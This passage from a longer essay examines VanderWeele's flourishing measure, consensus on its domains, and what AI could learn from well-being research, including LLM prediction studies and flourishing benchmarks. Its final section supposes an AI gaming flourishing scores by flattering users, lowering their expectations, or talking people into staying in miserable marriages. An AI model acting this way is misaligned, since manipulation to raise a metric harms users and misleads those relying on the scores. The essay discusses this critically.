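VanderWeele's main defense against such complaints is consensus. He told the Harvard Chan School's *Human flourishing and public health* (2019) that his two criteria, that nearly everyone wants a thing and wants it for its own sake, "can help shape consensus on what to measure". He makes the modest claim that whatever else a tradition includes in flourishing, it will also include these five domains.

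VanderWeele applies the same limit to public policy. He argues that governments should promote any aspect of flourishing on which a society can reach broad consensus. Officials tend to concentrate on physical health and the economy because people agree about those, but he argues that almost everyone also wants happiness, purpose, good relationships and to be a good person. Doctors and patients need less agreement, because a psychiatrist and a patient can decide through dialogue which aspects to work on even if they understand flourishing differently. In *Flourishing, Mental Health Professionals and the Role of Normative Dialogue*, Zohny, Savulescu and colleagues see this as harder, because there is no consensus on how to define flourishing and some patients hold controversial views about what is good for them.

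Consensus is a good guide to what a government may aim at, since it's fairer to tax people for things they want, but it's a weaker guide to what is good. John Stuart Mill argued that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it, and critics have objected ever since that people desire many things that aren't worth having. Nearly everybody likes sugar, and many people want high rank for its own sake, as Millgram pointed out against Foot. VanderWeele's criteria could let high rank onto the list if enough people wanted it that way.

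A neo-Aristotelian can give desire some weight, as Aristotle did with what everyone pursues. A desire that nearly all members of a species share is at least a clue to what they need. Thirst is a reliable sign that the body needs water. But even a universal desire can mislead, since a craving for sugar was a better guide when sugar was scarce. We need to know something about human life to tell which desires mislead.

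The Global Flourishing Study has tested whether people do want these things. Lomas, Felton and colleagues (2026), in *People almost universally value having good character, happiness, health, meaning, and relationships*, analyzed the answers of 131,487 people in 22 countries, who rated the importance of seven outcomes from 0 to 10:

| Outcome | Average importance |
|---|---|
| Being a good person | 8.9 |
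| Being healthy | 8.8 |
| Having good relationships | 8.7 |
| Being happy | 8.5 |
| Having a meaningful life | 8.5 |
| Having plenty of money to do what you want | 8.0 |
| Having a religious or spiritual life | 7.0 |

This is good evidence for the first criterion, and the result could have been different. All five domains were rated above money, and character was rated highest, which supports VanderWeele's decision to include it when most earlier measures hadn't. But people may exaggerate how much they care about being good, since giving it a low rating would be embarrassing.

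The ratings don't test the second criterion, because people can rate something as highly important even when they value it as a means to something else. Money, for example, got an 8. The ratings also can't show that the list is complete, because people rated only the seven outcomes the researchers gave them, which didn't include freedom, knowledge or children.

In Kenya, Nigeria and Tanzania, people put religious or spiritual life first (in Nigeria it seems to have tied with health). So in three of the 22 countries, the score leaves out what people say matters most. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that theology determined the contents of the questionnaire. It's also a problem for VanderWeele, who thinks we can't understand how people are progressing toward the ends they consider most important without considering spiritual well-being.

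Replacing equal weights with each domain's average importance in the table raises the score of the respondent who worried about money only from 6.33 to 6.37. The ratings are so close together that weighting by them makes almost no difference, and which domains are on the list matters far more.

The way researchers ask the question affects how much consensus they find. *Cross-national variation in how members of the community define flourishing mental health* describes a survey in five nations that asked people to pick the statements that best reflect flourishing. No statement won a majority, though the nations largely agreed in their rankings. The top ten included a sense of worth, good sleep and freedom from excessive worry. So people call nearly everything important when they rate goods one at a time, but they differ a good deal when they have to choose what best reflects flourishing. The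 flourishing score leaves out sleep and covers worry only in its questions about money and basic needs.

### Mixed claims

Philosophers of science have worked out a way to describe research of this kind. Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls a hypothesis *mixed* if it meets two conditions:

1. It is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation.
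2. The definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgment about the nature of that variable.

"Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is a mixed claim because researchers can test it only after deciding what well-being is. "Employed people have higher flourishing scores" is also mixed if we take the score to measure living well.

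Alexandrova distinguishes this from other ways in which values enter science. Values influence what scientists choose to study, how they treat their subjects and how much evidence they demand before announcing that a drug causes heart attacks. Physicists face these influences too. Mixed claims are different because the value judgment is part of what the claim means. Researchers can look for better evidence on whether commuters are simply unhappy people to start with, but more data on commuters won't help them decide whether well-being is happiness or good character.

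The judgment can also be implicit. Alexandrova notes that a researcher may never think about what well-being is, and instead follow a procedure that the founders of a research program adopted. That could easily happen in the Global Flourishing Study, whose papers share their methods. Some scientists go further and think it isn't their job to work out what true well-being is. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, Alexandrova calls this attitude a big mistake.

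The philosopher Ernest Nagel made an older proposal that would separate the two parts. He distinguished *appraising* something, which means endorsing an ideal and judging whether the thing meets it, from *estimating* how far it has the features of a given ideal. A scientist could then say that people who attend services do better by the standard of the twelve questions, and leave others to decide whether the standard is any good. Callicles could accept that claim, but he could also ignore it, and so could a government or a neo-Aristotelian, because it doesn't imply that anybody is living well.

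Alexandrova would keep mixed claims in science, but she warns of two dangers. Scientists may overlook the values in their work, and they may impose those values on people who have reason to reject them. She proposes three rules, which fit the Harvard group's work quite well:

- **Bring the value presuppositions to light.** VanderWeele has published his definition, his criteria and his account of the person, which is more than many researchers do. Willen and colleagues would reply that users of the questionnaire also need to know about its religious background.
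- **Check whether the presuppositions hold up under disagreement.** The group does this for money by publishing results both ways. The differences between groups, such as attenders and non-attenders, are similar in both versions, so people who disagree about money can still accept them. The order of the countries isn't, so they can't accept that.
- **Consult the relevant parties.** More than 150 scholars commented on the survey. Scholars aren't the only relevant parties, though, and the 116 people in the pretest interviews were asked how they understood the questions, not whether these were the right ones.

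Prinzing takes a similar view of the whole field in *Positive psychology is value-laden*. Well-being consists of what is good for people, Prinzing argues, so nobody can study it without making claims about what is good for them, and psychologists should embrace this instead of denying it. Kristjánsson quotes a remark by Tiberius that denying it leaves them in a weaker position than necessary. For example, a psychologist who says only that people everywhere value kindness can't recommend kindness on that basis alone.

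Tiberius and Daniel Haybron propose that governments avoid choosing between theories of well-being by promoting what the people affected see as good for them. This reduces the danger of imposing values, but it won't help a neo-Aristotelian find out what is good, because the mafia boss also has a view about what is good for him.

### Which conclusions are circular?

If VanderWeele had replaced the two money questions in his flourishing measure with two about chess, someone who answered 10 to both would score 1.67 points higher than someone who answered 0 to both and gave the same answers to the other questions. Researchers would find, in every country, that keen chess players had higher flourishing scores. Nobody would conclude from this that chess is part of flourishing, because the researchers had put chess in the measure.

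So we can test for circularity by asking whether the answers could have come out in a way that counted against the conclusion. If they couldn't, the conclusion comes from the design of the questionnaire. Applied to some conclusions that people might draw, the test gives these results:

| Conclusion | Could the answers have counted against it? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Health is part of flourishing | No, if the evidence is the flourishing score | An argument about human life |
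| People of good character have higher flourishing scores | Only partly, because two questions are about character | A score without those questions |
| Friendship improves health | Yes | Evidence about causes |
| People who attend services have higher flourishing scores | Yes, because attendance isn't one of the questions | Nothing |
| People who attend services live better | Partly | Agreement that the score tracks living well |
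| People everywhere value these domains | Yes | Questions that don't lead people to the answer |

"Friendship improves health" is the most useful kind of claim for a neo-Aristotelian. It is a mixed claim, because "health" involves a standard of how a body or mind should work. But people who disagree about almost everything else can accept that standard. Data can also fail to support the claim, and Chen and colleagues' data did not support it for physical health. If we already agree that health is good, data that support the claim also support the judgment that humans need friends.

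The survey can't show that friendship is good apart from its effects. It also can't show by itself that justice is a virtue, because someone has to decide either that the outcomes of justice are worth having or that justice belongs in a good life whatever its outcomes.

The list of domains could still turn out to be wrong. If people in several countries rated a meaningful life at 3 out of 10 and everything else at 8 or 9, nearly universal desire would no longer be a reason to include meaning. The published averages are nowhere near this. The second criterion, that people value a domain as an end in itself, is harder to meet. Researchers could test it by describing two lives that are equal in happiness, health and friendship, only one of which has a sense of purpose. If most people had no preference, meaning would be a means, like money, and by VanderWeele's rule it should become optional.

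VanderWeele could answer that humans are rational beings and need meaning whether or not they want it. He would then be relying on his account of the person instead of on consensus, so a poll about what people want would no longer be a strong objection. A stronger objection might be the discovery of many communities whose members were healthy, affectionate and fair to one another, had no idea of a purpose in life, and seemed to lack nothing, both to themselves and to outsiders who had lived among them for years. He could insist that all of them were defective, as the jellyfish expert first thought of the little jelly with too many mouths. But with enough such communities, it would be more reasonable to conclude that his description of human beings was wrong.

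## What could an AI learn about human good from this research?

An AI could search every digitized ethnography, diary and survey for communities that live well without any idea of a purpose in life, a search that could take anthropologists decades. Current AI systems can also write and run the regressions and sensitivity analyses that flourishing research depends on, and anyone can download the data. *Idea2Plan* (2025), a test of how well AI can plan research, includes a plan for a 22-country flourishing study that closely resembles the real one and shares its aim of separating universal predictors from local ones.

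So let's grant that an AI could do all the statistics. What it would then know about human good depends on which of three jobs it is doing:

| Role | What goes in | What comes out | Value premise | Whose premise it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Survey answers | "People who do this score higher, by this much, in these countries" | A higher score means a better life | The designers of the questionnaire |
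| Critic | Survey answers, other evidence and a standard for questions and domains | "This question fails" or "this domain doesn't belong" | The standard | Statisticians, VanderWeele or the people surveyed |
| Judge | The findings and an account of human life | "Humans need this" or "this is a virtue" | The account of human life | Whoever wrote the texts or instructions the AI relies on |

The analyst can do without its premise by talking only about scores, but then its findings aren't yet about living well.

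### Calculating answers and guessing them

An AI analyst can work with people's actual survey answers. *Human Wellbeing and Machine Learning* (2022) applied algorithms that look for complicated patterns to large German, British and American surveys. The German survey covers about 30,000 people and 400 variables. No algorithm could predict more than about 30% of the variation in people's well-being, and the variables that mattered were the ones researchers already knew about. This supports the earlier research, but it leaves about 70% of the variation to temperament, noise or things the surveys didn't ask about.

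The AI can also guess what people would answer, which is much cheaper than asking them. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models (AI systems trained on huge amounts of text) on descriptions of 64,000 people in 64 countries from the World Values Survey, a survey of attitudes. The models had to predict each person's life satisfaction from facts such as income, health and country. Their predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression.

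Most of the models treated education as a steady benefit, although it makes little difference once income, marriage and work are held constant. They gave too little weight to people's sense of freedom and understated the differences between countries. Among people in similar circumstances, countries' average life satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, but the models mostly predicted averages within half a point of the American level. They underestimated how satisfied Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians are.

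To investigate the cause, the researchers showed the models fabricated papers about nonsense conditions. In one pair, listening to unicorn voices and having a dinosaur companion, one condition supposedly raised life satisfaction and the other lowered it. The researchers then asked about five conditions whose wording fell between the two. In three of the four models, predictions shifted smoothly with the wording, and the pattern reversed when the researchers swapped the two effects. A model that works this way might learn that religious services are associated with higher scores and extend the finding to anything that sounds religious.

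Newer models do better in some respects. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) had six of them predict the life satisfaction of 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories. Among real people, each step up a ten-step income ladder went with 0.22 points more life satisfaction, and the models predicted 0.24 to 0.28. They also correctly predicted that satisfaction varies more among poor people than among rich people. But their predictions varied too little from person to person. Within income groups, the standard deviation averaged 2.17 for real people and 0.86 for the predictions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came closest, at 1.64.

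To test whether humans need something, a neo-Aristotelian would look for people who lack it and live well anyway. A model that simulates survey respondents by predicting typical answers will tend to leave these people out. Simulated respondents may be useful for planning a survey, but they are poor evidence about what humans need.

### The critic's standard

An AI critic would look for questions and domains that fail. Much of this work is routine, such as checking in every country whether a question distinguishes people who really differ. But a critic needs a standard for failure, and different standards give opposite verdicts on character:

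- *Answers should rise and fall together.* The two character questions would be among the first to go, because they correlate only weakly with life satisfaction.
- *A domain should help people do well in other domains later.* Character fails again, since it predicted no other domain among the American employees.
- *Nearly everyone should want it.* Character comes first, because people in the Global Flourishing Study rated being a good person above everything else on the list.

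More data would make these results more precise but wouldn't show which standard to use. Critics who drop character from a measure of flourishing because it doesn't correlate with the rest are assuming that flourishing is one underlying quantity, as Blanchflower does about well-being. If they keep it because people want it, they are accepting VanderWeele's view that a measure should include what nearly everyone desires.

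### What a benchmark score shows

Some researchers already use AI as a judge of what helps people flourish. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which scores models from 0 to 100. The benchmark comes from Gloo, which builds AI tools for faith-based and mission-driven organizations, according to Axios' *Boulder-based Gloo evaluates AI on faith values* (2026). The first version had 1,229 questions on VanderWeele's six domains and a seventh, faith and spirituality.

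About 69% of the questions had fixed answers, and many of these came from existing exams. Examples include which hormone links obesity to endometrial cancer and which prayer is the most important in Judaism. The rest were open-ended, such as "How can I tell if I am isolating myself too much?" Other models, acting as experts on each domain, graded the replies against 25 yes-or-no questions. More than a third of the available points depended on whether a reply mentioned the domain's principles and was consistent with them. A reply that promoted harmful behavior lost 100 points, enough to reduce any score to zero.

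The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven domain scores (the seventh root of their product). Like multiplying the mafia boss's other answers by his character score, this stops strength in one domain from fully making up for weakness in another. OpenAI's o3 ranked first of 28 models with 72, despite scoring only 43 on faith. Leaving faith out raises its score to 78.

VanderWeele considers religious community a pathway to flourishing, not a component of it. Hilliard and colleagues added faith as a component, partly because the Barna Group, which researches faith and culture, had found that active churchgoers tend to flourish more. But a finding that faith helps people flourish supports treating it as a cause. Counting it as a component requires a further value judgment, which Hilliard and colleagues provide when they say that many people consider faith essential to a good life.

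The models averaged 32% on the fixed-answer Character questions but 87 on the open ones. Each fixed-answer question describes two actions, such as helping a friend escape from prison, and the model must choose which are clearly wrong by "ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020". GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that was also one of the judges, got 6% on these, though guessing among four options should give about 25%. A result that far below chance probably reflects trouble with the format more than moral ignorance.

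Scores also changed when the test changed. After a panel of human experts reviewed the questions, Gloo cut them to 807 and rebalanced them. On the new version, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o mini each scored 12 points higher. It's unlikely that all three models' understanding of human good had improved by the same amount.

Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, then put the same 807 questions to 20 models and graded the answers from a Christian point of view:

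| Domain | Points lost | Christian version | General version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Character | 10 | 56 | 66 |
| Relationships | 11 | 73 | 84 |
| Finances | 16 | 67 | 83 |
| Meaning | 19 | 55 | 74 |
| Happiness | 21 | 61 | 82 |
| Faith | 31 | 48 | 79 |
| Overall | 17 | 61 | 78 |

Two versions of xAI's Grok 4 led the general test with 85 but got only 63 on the Christian one, where Alibaba's Qwen3 led with 70. In one example, a reply tells someone hurt by a friend that forgiving can help them heal. The reply gains points on the general test but loses them on the Christian one for treating forgiveness as a way to cope. Foot might have made a similar complaint without citing Scripture, if she thought people sometimes owe their friends forgiveness.

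Skytland and colleagues say that these scores measure how well a model fits a particular point of view, not whether it is correct. This also applies to the general version, which has a point of view too.

The judges are not very stable either. Gloo (2026) reran the test in June on 36 models, the best of which scored 83 or 84 on the general version. Between December and June, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on the fixed-answer Character questions fell from 83% to 37%. GPT OSS 120B improved, but it is an open model whose weights stay the same after release, so its gain must come from chance, how it was run or the judges. The Faith judge rated 24% of the model's replies to questions from other domains as relevant to faith in December and 39% in June, and Gloo doesn't know why.

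Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, make criticisms that apply to tests like this. Developers rarely check that a benchmark measures what they claim, and scoring single replies misses harms that build up over a conversation, such as encouraging someone to depend on the model. ImpactBench therefore has simulated users talk to each model for six turns. In 48,540 such conversations, ten models showed the desired behavior in 68.7% of the tests for good behavior and avoided the harm in 53.1% of the tests for harm. When human experts reviewed a sample, their majority verdict matched the AI judge's 83.3% of the time.

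These are real improvements, but they were measured with simulated users, so they don't show that anyone's life got better. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their benchmark, since finding out whether a model's advice helps people flourish would mean following those people over time. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also ask who should draw the line between healthy affirmation and harmful flattery, a question that testing can't settle.

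A high score shows that a model can give advice that fits a stated account of human good. Skytland and colleagues note that models can also write in a Christian voice when asked. Someone clever like Callicles could do this too without believing any of it. Knowing several accounts of human good is useful, and most people know only one or two well, but it isn't the same as knowing which is right.

A language model is an imperfect match for Thompson's Martian, who has to learn about humans by observing them, because the model has learned from what people wrote about their own grief, promises and regrets. Thompson thinks we recognize human virtues by using our own sense of what counts as a reason. A benchmark can't show whether a model has such a sense or only reproduces what people with that sense tend to write.

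### Twenty countries against two

Suppose an AI analyzes every wave of the Global Flourishing Study, somehow rules out confounding, and finds that eating with neighbors every week raises flourishing scores in 20 countries but lowers them in the other two. The reversed results for marriage in India and Tanzania are a real case a little like this.

The AI could reach at least four verdicts:

| Verdict | What it would mean | Evidence that would support it | What the evidence leaves open |
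|---|---|---|---|
| Local exception | Humans need company, and people in the two countries get it in other ways | They live in large households and already have plenty of company | Whether company is the need and eating with neighbors just a way to meet it |
| Mismeasurement | The meals help there too, but the answers don't show it | The questions work badly there, and health records improve | Whether good health is a better sign of living well than people's answers |
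| Defect in the two societies | Something there spoils a good practice | Scores rise wherever that thing is absent | Whether that thing is a defect or just a different way of life |
| No human need | The practice suits some societies and not others | Many people everywhere do well without it | Whether the survey's outcomes cover everything that matters in a human life |

Padgett and colleagues assume that the true effects in different countries follow a normal distribution. If the average effect is 0.25 and the standard deviation between countries is 0.2, zero lies 1.25 standard deviations below the average. About 10.6% of countries should then have a negative effect, which is 2.3 out of 22. So the two exceptions might just be the low end of ordinary variation. But the AI still couldn't infer from this whether the countries at the low end have a defect or live well in their own way.

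Better data can largely settle whether there is mismeasurement, but it's much harder to choose between a defect and a difference. Suppose the AI discovers that hosts in the two countries have to serve a lavish meal, that many go into debt to pay for it, and that neighbors who agree to eat simply are better off. One person will conclude that competition for status has corrupted hospitality there, which is a defect in those societies. Another will say that hospitality there is about honor, which is worth some debt, and that weekly meals don't suit it. Even if they agree on all the data, they can still disagree about what honor is worth.

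Thompson's jellyfish expert solved a similar problem by recognizing a new species. That solution doesn't work here, because the people in all 22 countries share one life form.

An AI that relied on its own expectations about people might never face the choice. If it understated the differences between countries, as the models in the 2025 study did, its simulated respondents in all 22 countries would probably benefit from eating with their neighbors.

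### Could many datasets expose a mistaken list?

The strongest reason for optimism is that an AI could combine far more evidence than any research group and use each source to check the others for errors. Response styles and poor memory distort survey answers, and social media posts come from people who like to post. Death records avoid both problems but contain nothing about friendship. If a domain looked unimportant in all three sources, it would be hard to attribute that to a single flaw.

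Researchers have begun to collect data that an AI could learn from. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (2026) compares surveys with the Human Flourishing Geographic Index, which was built by using language models to classify about 10 billion tweets. The index covers 32 indicators in 61 countries from 2011 to 2023. *Spatial Heterogeneity in Climate Risk and Human Flourishing* (2026) uses the index's US data, based on 2.6 billion tweets, to study how climate risk relates to well-being across counties.

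But the index takes its framework from the Harvard program. Comparing the tweets with the surveys could show whether they measure the same thing and reveal problems with either, but it would provide little evidence about whether VanderWeele chose the right domains. To judge that, an AI would need evidence collected without his list in mind.

Freedom is a good candidate for a domain missing from the list of flourishing domains. In the World Values Survey, people who feel free to choose how to live are much more satisfied with their lives, and none of the twelve flourishing questions is about freedom. But freedom might matter only because free people find better jobs and friends. To check, an AI could search diaries, interviews and surveys for people who are happy, healthy, purposeful, kind, well loved and financially secure but not free, such as a contented wife who needs her husband's permission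 to leave the house. If such people very often said after gaining their freedom that they had been missing something important, the list would look incomplete.

The argument needs a value premise, that people who have lived both ways are usually good judges of which is better. John Stuart Mill relied on a similar idea, and many people who disagree about religion or politics could accept it. It can be disputed, because people adapt to their lives and may defend whatever they ended up with. But it assumes far less than a theory of human good, and it would let evidence count against VanderWeele's list. An AI could also try several premises of this kind and see which conclusions hold under all of them. This is probably the most valuable thing an AI could do with flourishing research, because it could find errors in the list without settling what human good is.

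### Better answers, same lives

An AI that tries to raise people's flourishing scores intervenes in their lives, unlike one that acts only as an analyst, critic or judge. VanderWeele himself favors something close to this. In *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, VanderWeele and Teubner (2026) grant that training models to direct people towards the six domains involves value judgments, but argue that such models would, however imperfectly, help people more than current ones do. They would also like chatbots to send people back to friends, teachers and counselors more often.

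Guiding someone towards friendship is different from raising their answer to a question about friendship. One of the twelve statements is "My relationships are as satisfying as I would want them to be". A chatbot could raise a lonely man's answer by helping him make friends, or by persuading him to want less from people. It could raise his answers about character by praising him until he believes he always acts to promote good. If it added three points to each of his four answers on character and relationships, his ten-question score would rise by 1.2, even if he had made no new friends and was no kinder than before.

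Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, two of whom work in the Harvard program, propose making flourishing part of what AI systems aim at. In their formula, a system maximizes

*R* = α*Π* + β*F*

where *Π* is profit, engagement or output, *F* is flourishing, and α and β are weights. As AI makes goods more abundant, they would let β approach 1, so that flourishing becomes the dominant aim. *F* has six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. Character is no longer a dimension of its own. Moral orientation is now a part of spiritual well-being, which the twelve questions leave out.

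Ruan and colleagues don't think that *F* is ready to serve as a reward for an AI. They would approve a system only if it met several conditions, including that no important dimension falls below an agreed threshold and that no affected group suffers an unacceptable loss. In their example, a company whose AI raises output by 15% and cuts errors by 12% while workers lose autonomy, security and meaning would have to redesign the system. These rules can detect a loss hidden by a gain elsewhere, but not a chatbot that inflates every answer at once.

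Ruan and colleagues' better safeguard against cheating is to combine surveys with records of time spent together, volunteering, divorce and much else. Someone's loneliness score may stay the same while they spend fewer hours with loved ones and have fewer people to call when they are ill. Adding these records makes cheating harder, but a powerful system could influence these figures too. For example, it could lower the divorce rate by talking people into staying in miserable marriages.

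Ruan and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues gave people more or less flattering chatbots for three weeks. People given the more flattering chatbots ended up less satisfied with their in-person interactions and more likely to go back to the chatbot. So a well-chosen survey question can detect this sort of harm, at least when nobody has trained the chatbot to improve people's answers.

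VanderWeele and Teubner believe that companion chatbots relieve loneliness for a while but probably harm people in the long run, and they want developers to stop making most or all of them. They also recommend randomized trials that use the twelve questions to measure how AI products affect people. Such trials are a good way to test a product whose makers had some other goal. But if the makers had trained it to raise people's scores on those questions, higher scores in the trial would be weak evidence that anybody was living better.
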